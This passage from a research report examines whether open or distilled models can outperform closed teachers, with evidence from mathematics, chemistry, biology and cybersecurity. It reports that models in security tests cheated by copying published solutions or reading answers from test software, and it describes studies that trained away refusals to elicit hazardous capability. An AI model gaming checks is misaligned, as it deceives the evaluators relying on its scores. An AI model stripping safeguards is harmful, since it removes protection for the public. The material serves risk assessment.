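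Yet in 2026, AI systems at the leading laboratories proved mathematical results that people had sought for decades and no earlier model had reached. Those proofs were in nobody's training data, so training can produce models that find new solutions. We can't tell from the proofs how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the systems also had very strong pretraining and could make many attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that a program typing at random would also find correct answers with enough attempts, so it would be a weak defense of their view to say that the model before reinforcement learning would eventually have found the same proofs.

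Small students are unlikely to repeat this, mainly because finding rare successes takes too many attempts. At one success in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one, and an attempt at a research problem can be very long. A frontier laboratory starts with a stronger model, which succeeds more often, and can pay for far more attempts. Wen and colleagues needed 32 processors for over two weeks to repeat one published training run on a 32B model, and reached about 44% accuracy, compared with over 50% in the original. They say that cost has kept most research on this training to models of that size or smaller. The published experiments may therefore understate what reinforcement learning can do at a frontier laboratory, and the laboratories' discoveries are a poor guide to what a small open student could do.

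## Can tools and repeated attempts put a weaker student ahead?

Tools and repeated attempts change how people use a model without changing its weights. They can put a weaker student ahead of its teacher on some tasks, but mostly when the teacher doesn't get the same tools and number of attempts.

### The arithmetic of cheap attempts

Suppose a student succeeds on 20% of its attempts, and each attempt costs a tenth as much as one by its teacher, which succeeds 50% of the time. For the price of one teacher attempt, a user can buy ten from the student. If the attempts are independent and a perfect verifier picks out any success, the student succeeds with probability

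$$1-(1-0.2)^{10}\approx 0.89$$

compared with 0.50 for the teacher. Four student attempts are already enough to pass 50%, so the student would still lead if it cost a quarter as much as the teacher.

With a larger budget, the student's lead stops mattering, because at least one of ten teacher attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the 100 student attempts that the same money buys can hardly improve on that. The lead therefore matters when money is short, or when the user can't get more teacher attempts because its maker rations access or the model refuses. In a hazardous field, rationing and refusals probably matter more than money.

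The calculation also assumes that every task is equally hard for the student. If the student always solves the same 20% of tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts still give 20%. If it instead solves half the tasks on 40% of attempts and never solves the other half, its average is still 20%, but ten attempts give 49.7%, slightly below the teacher's single-attempt rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that real agents' attempts are correlated.

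In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of faults in real software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56% at least once, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. They also compared prices, using the same scaffold for every model.

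| Model | Attempts per fault | Faults fixed | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (open) | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The open model won for under a third of the price, but by much less than the simple formula predicts. By that formula, five independent attempts, each with a 15.9% chance of success, would have fixed 58% of the faults. The closed models also got only one attempt. The same tests selected and graded the successful fix, but someone repairing a new fault may have no such tests.

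Given the same total computation, a smaller model can beat a larger one on some tasks and lose on others. When Brown and colleagues compared two Llama models this way, the 8-billion-weight model solved more school mathematics, competition mathematics and formal proof problems than the 70-billion-weight one, but the larger model almost always did better on programming contests. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that extra computation could put a small model ahead of one 14 times larger, but only on problems where the small model already had some success. Pythia, an older family of open models, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

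### Choosing among the attempts

The simplest way to pick an answer from all these attempts is self-consistency, which samples many answers to a question and keeps the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reasoning that many paths can lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones.

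Self-consistency needs no verifier, but the answers must be short and definite enough to count, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, and the right answer must be the most common one. Suppose a model chooses between one right answer and one wrong one. If it is right 60% of the time, a majority of five samples is right 68% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and taking more samples lowers that further. With more than two possible answers, voting can still pick the right one for a student that is right 20% of the time, but only if each wrong answer comes up less often than that.

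Self-consistency, which samples several answers and picks the most common one, tends to favour the stronger model. With 40 samples per question, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while a model with 20 billion weights rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. If a student and its teacher both use self-consistency, the student may fall further behind.

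Voting also stops helping long before the student stops finding right answers to more problems. In Brown and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, an 8-billion-weight Llama model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 samples and to 98.4% in 10,000. Over the same range, using voting or reward models to choose an answer from the samples improved accuracy by at most about one point, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

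Best-of-n replaces the vote with a verifier or scoring model that picks the best of $n$ attempts. An experiment on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, shows how much the choice matters. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had the larger version of gpt-oss write 5,000 programs for each part of each problem. Contest rules allowed only 50 submissions per problem, so the researchers had to choose which programs to submit.

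The model first wrote test inputs, and programs that gave identical outputs on all of them were grouped together. The model then judged a representative of each group in about ten head-to-head comparisons, and the submissions came from the groups with the most wins. This method scored 446.75 points out of 600, enough for a gold medal at the 2025 contest. Choosing at random from the same programs scored 300.10, and choosing groups by majority vote scored 314.22.

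That result was below the score OpenAI reported for its closed system, whose computing budget is unknown. The gap between the programs the open model submitted and the best ones it wrote grew with the number of attempts, so better selection might have brought its score closer to OpenAI's.

Trained verifiers have improved since. In *SWE-World* (2026), an open agent with 32 billion weights solved 55.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt. Picking one of eight attempts with a verifier that predicts the results of the software's tests raised this to 68.2%, compared with 59.4% and 59.6% for two earlier verifiers. But *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) found that openly available verifiers trailed perfect selection by 15% at 16 attempts, and the gap kept growing.

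The owner of an open model may not need a closed one to check its attempts. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an open model that chose among three of its own runs, which raised its scores by 1.1 to 2.4 points on three sets of software repair tasks. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that an open model with 35 billion weights judged written proofs about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro when it combined several prompts aimed at its typical oversights. This result doesn't show that the model could have written the proofs itself.

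### When the verifier passes wrong answers

A verifier that sometimes accepts a wrong answer puts a limit on the student that no number of attempts can remove. Suppose the student is right with probability $p$ on each attempt, the verifier accepts every right answer, and it also accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. If the student keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the accepted answer is right with probability

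$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The student from the cost example has $p=0.2$. If the verifier passes 10% of wrong answers, the limit is 71%, and with ten attempts the student gets a right answer 69% of the time, compared with 89% with a perfect verifier. If the verifier passes 25% of wrong answers, the limit is 50%, and the student can never do better than one unchecked attempt by the teacher. The teacher benefits from the verifier too, and its limit is 91% when the verifier passes 10% of wrong answers.

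Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the benchmark's original tests, then ran them on a much more thorough set. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

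The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several models, that share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The weaker model's disadvantage may be greater than the formula above gives when $f$ is the same for both models, because its wrong programs may also be more likely to pass the tests.

More attempts can even do harm. The model solves easy tasks in its first few tries, so later tries go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. Those models are now old, and thorough test suites would raise that number, but the formula applies to any model with an imperfect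 verifier.

Formal mathematics comes closest to having a perfect verifier. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the checker rejects any proof with a gap. But someone still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) found that their system had "disproved" a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a valid proof, because whoever wrote the formal statement had left out a condition.

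### Open models against closed ones at the same budget

The most direct test of a student against its own teacher is in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025). Liu, Gao and colleagues let a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 search for solutions, with a reward model scoring its work. The student outscored R1 on AIME 2024, although without search it had trailed by more than 20 points in DeepSeek's own results.

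R1 answered in the ordinary way, without search or a reward model, so this doesn't show that the student would beat R1 if both had them. The right setup was also hard to find, because the best search method depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. Some reward models did worse than simple voting, and one gave high scores to short, wrong answers.

Moalla and colleagues at Meta provide a fairer comparison, though not between a student and its teacher. They put several models in the same scaffold and had them write Lean proofs for PutnamBench, 672 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. Each model made one long attempt per problem, which ended when the checker accepted a proof or the budget ran out. The costs are averages over all problems, including failures, and the researchers had to estimate the open model's costs.

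| Model | Average cost per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | $0.46 | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | $1.08 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | $5.28 | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | $6.32 | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | $6.63 | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | $9.17 | 99.7% |

DeepSeek, the open model, solved 89.0% of the problems at about a fifth of the price of a closed model, so it is the better choice for someone content with that rate. Reaching 95% requires paying for a closed model, at least within the budgets tested. DeepSeek might have solved more with a larger budget.

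The closed models lead by much more on harder problems. On 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 with up to $14.35 per problem, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer closed model, solved 90 at $38. A configuration mistake had switched off a part of DeepSeek's scaffold that had been worth about seven points on PutnamBench, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 47 problems.

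*AgentFloor* (2026) found that a small open model performed about as well as GPT-5, a closed model from August 2025, in everyday tool use. The open model, Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, scored 0.4 points higher across 30 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.0 points lower to 5.1 points higher. Each task it completed cost about a fifteenth as much as with GPT-5 when it ran on a desktop computer, and about a third as much when it ran on a rented processor. The choice of hardware can therefore cause a fivefold change in the price advantage that decides a matched-budget comparison.

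A weaker model can also take the lead because the stronger one was run at reduced effort. *PROBE* (2026) tested how well agents found bugs in ordinary software that its maintainers had later fixed. Two cheap open models, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, beat GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort on a combined measure of bugs found and false alarms, at under a fifth of the cost. Sol found 11.4% of the known bugs at low effort and 20.8% at high effort, and no agent in the study reached 21%.

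There is also good evidence against the cheaper model. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) compared two closed OpenAI models, one priced nine times higher per token than the other, which is close to the ratio in the cost example. The more expensive model reached better scores for the same money. It produced fewer algorithms, but each was better, and the cheaper model's larger number of algorithms didn't make up for their lower quality.

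A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per task either. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), a local Qwen model scored 37 and 24 out of about 42 in its two runs, roughly ten points below the closed models on average. At hosted prices, the tokens it used would have cost $41 and $179, compared with a typical $3.60 for the closed models. Running the model locally avoids those charges but still takes time and electricity.

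Ten separate attempts may also be a poor use of the teacher's token budget if the teacher is a recent model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Averaged over six closed models, ten short attempts solved 70.1% of the software engineering tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and one long attempt solved 67.3%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, ten short attempts averaged 65.3% and one long attempt 62.5%, but the three newest models, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did better with one long attempt. The FrontierMath result is weak evidence on its own because it covers only 12 problems, but the benefit of splitting the budget also shrank with newer models on the other four benchmarks.

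### What a scaffold adds

A scaffold can give a model a source of information it lacks, such as a search engine or library index, or a way to check its work, such as a compiler or test suite. It can also keep the model working after a failure. Search could compensate for the gaps in knowledge that hold small students back on science questions, but only if someone has written the missing fact down and the model can recognise it. Checking requires a test whose result the model can trust and act on.

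In Moalla and colleagues' scaffold, the model edits a proof, and Lean returns the errors after every change. The model can also search a library of known theorems or try out a fragment of a proof. If the final checker rejects its submission, another model call summarises what has worked and failed so far, and the attempt continues.

Gemini 3 Flash solved 49 of 100 PutnamBench problems with only the file and Lean's error messages, and 69 with all the tools. Adding just one search tool, or just the ability to test fragments, produced most of that gain. Looking up a theorem and guessing its name until Lean accepts it are partly interchangeable in this setting, but they wouldn't be in a field where each guess takes a week to test.

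McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps models to be told which of their answers are right. They let models resubmit answers with and without this feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback helped more on the knowledge test, but outside an exam, users are least likely to have feedback on questions of that kind.

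### Do scaffolds help weak or strong models more?

In several comparisons, the weaker model gains more from scaffolding. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software tasks ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. The difference is large, though the stronger models had less room to improve and the two ranges don't cover the same scaffolds.

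A strong model can also write the scaffold for a weak one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by other models raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.488 to 0.763. With the best of these scaffolds, it scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 and the larger gpt-oss on every benchmark, though neither of those had a scaffold. A scaffold designed by people still did better on tasks whose reasoning was hard to express in ordinary code. A closed model can therefore help an open one without training it.

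Weak models seem to benefit from tools because they make more mistakes that software can prevent. Moalla and colleagues looked at an older scaffold in which models often tried to load parts of the theorem library that didn't exist. This caused 42.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed checks but only 0.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Their own scaffold loads the library in advance. Flash solved 18 problems in the old scaffold, fewer than Opus. In the new one, it solved 69 to Opus's 61, with the same $20 limit per problem.

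But strong models can gain a lot too. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 of the 100 hard algebra problems in Anthropic's coding scaffold, 73 with Moalla and colleagues' Lean tools added, and 83 in their full scaffold. Part of the problem in Anthropic's scaffold was that the model stopped too early. Across two benchmarks, it ended its work normally without an accepted proof on 30 problems that it solved in the full scaffold. On 28 of them, it left a file that the checker rejected. Adding the Lean tools was enough for it to solve 20 of the 30.

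A poorly suited scaffold can hurt the stronger model. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested two models on writing a missing piece of a program. A ten-step scaffold raised the 7-billion-weight model's score from 5.85 to 24.51 but lowered the 32-billion-weight model's from 66.57 to 39.62. In the scaffold, the models had to find the relevant file, which was otherwise supplied with the question. With 75 steps, the larger model's score recovered to 63.51.

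Scaffolds may affect token use more than scores. Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the open model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. GLM-5.3, also open, used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds tested. For a student like Kimi K3, the right scaffold could allow twice as many attempts with the same number of tokens.

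## What has been measured in biology and chemistry?

In programming and mathematics, a student model can outperform its teacher because a computer can easily check the student's answers. Biology and chemistry have far fewer such checks. In published results, one student clearly outperformed an open teacher on chemistry problems that software can grade, but none clearly outperformed an unrestricted closed teacher.

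### Why the routes are narrower

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Running a test suite takes seconds, but an experiment can take days or weeks and uses up materials and a skilled person's time. Sun and colleagues' puzzle-solving model made roughly 350,000 attempts before its success rate began to climb. If each attempt had been a one-week experiment, a laboratory running 100 at a time would have needed about 67 years to finish.

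Experiments are also noisy. A correct procedure can fail because a reagent has degraded or someone mishandled a sample, and training on that result would make the model less likely to give a good answer. Repeated attempts are much less useful too, because someone has to carry out each one to find out whether it works.

Much laboratory know-how is unwritten. People learn it by watching colleagues and making mistakes, so a teacher model's training text contains little of it and a search engine can't find it. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit focused on nuclear and biological threats, calls the gap between AI's computational abilities and physical laboratory work "a significant constraint". It also predicts that a shortage of data will widen the divide between open and proprietary models, presumably because companies can pay for experiments and keep the results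 private.

A model's recall of facts depends on its size, which puts a small student at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) allows a fairly clean comparison, because the two models are from the same family but have 117 billion and 21 billion weights.

| Test | Larger model | Smaller model | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025, no tools | 92.5% | 91.7% | 0.8 |
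| GPQA, no tools | 80.1% | 71.5% | 8.6 |
| GPQA, with tools | 80.9% | 74.2% | 6.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 14.9% | 10.9% | 4.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 19.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 |

The smaller model almost matches the larger one in competition mathematics but falls well behind on graduate-level science, a gap OpenAI attributes to the model's size. Tools narrow the gap on both knowledge tests. OpenAI trained these models to browse the web and run Python, so a small student's poor memory limits it less than it appears to, at least for published facts.

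### Chemistry that a computer can check

Some scientific work takes place entirely on a computer, where results can be easy to check. In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, compared AI agents with PhD biologists who could also program. The frontier models consistently matched or beat the biologists on tasks built around well-documented procedures.

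The best evidence that easy checks can enable a student model to surpass its teacher comes from ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion weights. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) describe training it on harmless problems whose answers are molecules or reactions written as text.

DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, first wrote reasoning traces for a sample of the problems. R1 was right less than 1% of the time on many tasks, so the researchers kept traces that ended in wrong answers. They shortened the traces and fine-tuned the student on about 14,000 of them, mainly to give reinforcement learning a good starting point. Reinforcement learning then produced seven specialist models, five for one task each and two for groups of related tasks. The researchers distilled the specialists' correct answers into one student and put it through a final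 round of reinforcement learning.

The finished student was more accurate than every other model tested, including closed models such as OpenAI's o1, in every category of open-answer question. It clearly outperformed its teacher, R1, on the tasks where R1 almost never succeeded. The teacher may not have been essential. In an early experiment on one task, the researchers skipped the copying stage and used only reinforcement learning, and the model went from never succeeding to succeeding regularly.

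On multiple-choice questions, ether0 scored 50.1% and o1 scored 52.2%. These questions covered properties that no program can predict accurately, so the answers had to come from past laboratory measurements. Such measurements are scarce, and multiple-choice questions made up only about 2.5% of the 640,730 training problems. Narayanan and colleagues suggest ether0 did better on open-answer tasks because it had more of them to practise on, and because many had several right answers, which left more room to explore. With one worked example in the prompt, however, ether0 outscored the closed models on the multiple-choice questions.

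Even the checks that were easy to run had weaknesses. For some tasks, the verifier was a statistical model that predicted a molecule's properties, so an answer counted as correct if the predicted properties met the requirements, and nobody made the molecule. During development, models produced implausible structures that passed earlier versions of the checks, so the researchers had to add a test of whether a molecule was reasonable.

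The student's lead is also narrow. Narayanan and colleagues don't expect ether0 to do well in inorganic chemistry, because they trained it mainly on organic molecules. The training removed its ability to hold a conversation or follow general instructions, and it didn't learn to combine its chemistry knowledge with tools. Someone who needed help with a whole project, rather than answers to one kind of question, would probably still prefer the general models that ether0 beat.

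### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch. They then trained the larger gpt-oss model further, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods.

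For biology, the researchers trained away the model's refusals and used reinforcement learning with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into a deliberately flawed program. They compared the model's biology results with those of o3 without its refusals and three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), and its cybersecurity results with those of o3 only.

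The table gives the human scores that OpenAI used as yardsticks for its biology tests, and how the models compared.

| Skill tested | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers | Experts, about 20% | Further-trained gpt-oss above the experts but below o3 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Average, 40% | All models above; o3 highest |
| Correcting published procedures | Median expert, 42% | All models below; o3 highest |
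| Little-known practical knowledge | 80th-percentile expert, 63%; experts' consensus, 80% | All models between the two; o3 highest |
| Correcting unpublished procedures | 80th-percentile expert, 36.4% | All models below; o3 highest |

The models did worst, relative to experts, at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Wallace and colleagues had included extra training for this skill because of this gap, but the model still fell short of the expert level.

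Wallace and colleagues found that further-trained gpt-oss led o3 by one point on the test of little-known practical knowledge. In the model card, o3 comes first on that test as well. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, so the lead was small enough for a minor version change to reverse.

SecureBio also tested the further-trained model. On four sets of short biology questions, the model performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing. But after a full assessment that also included longer design tasks, agent tasks and conversations with experts, SecureBio judged the model to be below o3 in "overall reliability and depth".

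Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Self-consistency, or voting among many sampled answers, didn't raise the score on the test of little-known practical knowledge. Although gpt-oss was pretrained on about half as much biology text as OpenAI's closed o4-mini, the two models did equally well in biology, as they did on general tests. Recall may depend on model size, but halving the specialist text made no visible difference to these scores.

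In cybersecurity, further training barely improved gpt-oss on professional-level challenges, and the gain was within the margin of error. When each model had 12 attempts at every challenge, the further-trained gpt-oss scored three percentage points below o3. On five simulated networks, where an agent has to carry out an attack from start to finish, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without help.

The methods that had worked in biology helped little here. The original gpt-oss never refused the security tasks, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. More attempts would have raised the score, but the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching copies of public software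 could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

Closed models' outputs played only a small part in the study. o3 helped create some of the biology practice problems, which isn't the same as writing answers for a student to copy. In the cybersecurity work, the researchers did test distillation by fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful attempts by an unreleased predecessor of o3. This brought no improvement, even after gpt-oss had reworded those attempts in its own style. The study therefore provides evidence mainly about reinforcement learning and tools, and little evidence about what a student could gain from extensive training on a closed model's answers.

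Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) report in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that students distilled from a closed model narrowed their gap to the unrestricted teacher in hazardous chemistry by about 40%.

The OpenAI study is a good example of how to run such a test, since it removed refusals on both sides where they mattered and had outside experts review the method. But gpt-oss and o3 date from 2025, and much stronger open and closed models have replaced them, so the study can't establish how a 2026 open model would compare with a 2026 closed one after the same treatment. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach the level OpenAI treats as high risk.

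### Open and closed models in 2026

Closed models still led on specialist biology tests in April 2026, when SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without its external content filter. The model scored 52.0% on practical virology, 56.2% on molecular biology methods, 64.7% on knowledge of selected human pathogens and 53.2% on very rare expert knowledge. It outscored every expert who had taken the tests except one, who had answered only two questions on one test.

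SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with the leading open and closed models. No open model matched GPT-5.5 on any of the four tests, though a few closed models scored higher on at least one. The ranking among closed models is uncertain because some refused many questions. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the pathogen test and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but those may have been easier than average.

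The gap is smaller on general science. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, soon after its release in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open model at the time and about equal overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The table shows GLM-5.2's scores on two tests that mix biology, chemistry and physics.

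| Model | GPQA | FrontierScience |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 91.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 90.9% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 95.5% | 79.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 92.9% | 83.0% |

The standard errors are between 1.5 and 3.1 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference is on FrontierScience, where GLM-5.2 scored 8.5 points below Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 16.6 points if the scores are independent. GPQA no longer separates the models well because they all score above 90%. On a software test that CAISI wrote itself, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%, so similar scores on a familiar science test are weak evidence of equal ability.

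CAISI also gave the models sensitive biology questions, but it measured only whether they answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found a similar pattern among 52 models. The most cautious models refused almost all dangerous questions, and no open model came close to that refusal rate.

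*Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes a test by the research organisation RAND in which GLM-5.1 was the most successful model, at least among the open ones. Anthropic's closed models refused most of the tasks, and the researchers didn't try to get around the refusals, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.1 knows more biology. These evaluations measure the gap between open and closed models, but not how much an open model learned from a closed teacher, so they don't show whether distillation narrowed the gap.

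### From test scores to the laboratory

Models that score highly on tests have so far given beginners little help with laboratory work. By early 2025, o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests in chemistry and biology.

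AI models help novices a great deal on written and computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology experience difficult problems and up to 13 hours to work on them. Those with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so even on these tasks the novices failed to use some of the models' ability.

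In a real laboratory, most of the benefit from AI disappeared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. They had eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks without human guidance. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

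| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the most successful core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, and 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked were completed by more people in that group. So the models probably helped somewhat, but by much less than the written tests suggest.

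This may be because, according to the participants' records, the models gave usable instructions for some procedures but often made mistakes in a task that required choosing exact materials, and novices could not easily notice them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because videos show details that written answers leave out.

A distilled student that beat its teacher by a few points on a written biology test would therefore probably be little more help to a beginner in the lab. That conclusion may not last, because the trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5.5 has since outscored all the experts on SecureBio's virology test. It also may not apply to trained biologists, who have the practical skills the novices lacked and can more easily spot a model's mistakes. Neither trial measured how much AI would help them.

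## What has been measured in cybersecurity?

Cybersecurity offers a student the best chance of surpassing a closed teacher, because a computer can check many of the tasks and they are easy to retry. On some tests of attack skills, open models have caught up with closed models from a few months earlier. But no published result clearly shows an open student outscoring the closed model it learned from. The most detailed experiment with a known closed teacher compares two students with each other, and the developers of the strongest open models disclose little about whose outputs they trained on.

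### Why this field suits a student

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the student submits a short hidden text, the flag, and a computer checks whether it is correct. An exploit, a program that uses a flaw to make other software misbehave, is about as easy to check, because a tester can run it on a copy of the software and see whether it works. Reinforcement learning can use either result as a reward within minutes. After a failure, the tester resets the copy and the student tries again.

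Training on harmless tasks probably also transfers better in cybersecurity than in biology, because finding a flaw to fix it requires much the same code analysis as finding one to exploit it. A closed teacher's refusals therefore remove less of the useful training text.

However, the automatic checks are less reliable than they look. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 security tasks and audited 1,518 attempts. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. In the other passes they cheated, for example by finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the testing software. Explicit warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings.

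Earlier audits found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by the US standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The rate evidently depends a lot on the models and on what they can reach from the test environment.

Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold, which is enough to reverse the ranking of a student and its teacher. During training, a student that finds the flag without exploiting the vulnerability still earns the full reward, so reinforcement learning may teach it to search the test environment rather than to break into software.

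### OpenAI's experiment with reasoning traces

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, argues for hiding a model's exact reasoning and supports this with an experiment on security skills. A teacher model from OpenAI's Astra class worked through programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that users normally see and the other on the full traces. It then trained both further with light reinforcement learning.

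The researchers tested the students on two security tests, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. The scores in the table come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), and are for the largest budget, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count.

| Test | Student trained on | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | Points gained |
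|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench | Summaries | 13.9% | 26.2% | 12.3 |
| ExploitBench | Full traces | 20.3% | 36.0% | 15.7 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Summaries | 1.5% | 30.6% | 29.1 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Full traces | 13.3% | 38.4% | 25.1 |

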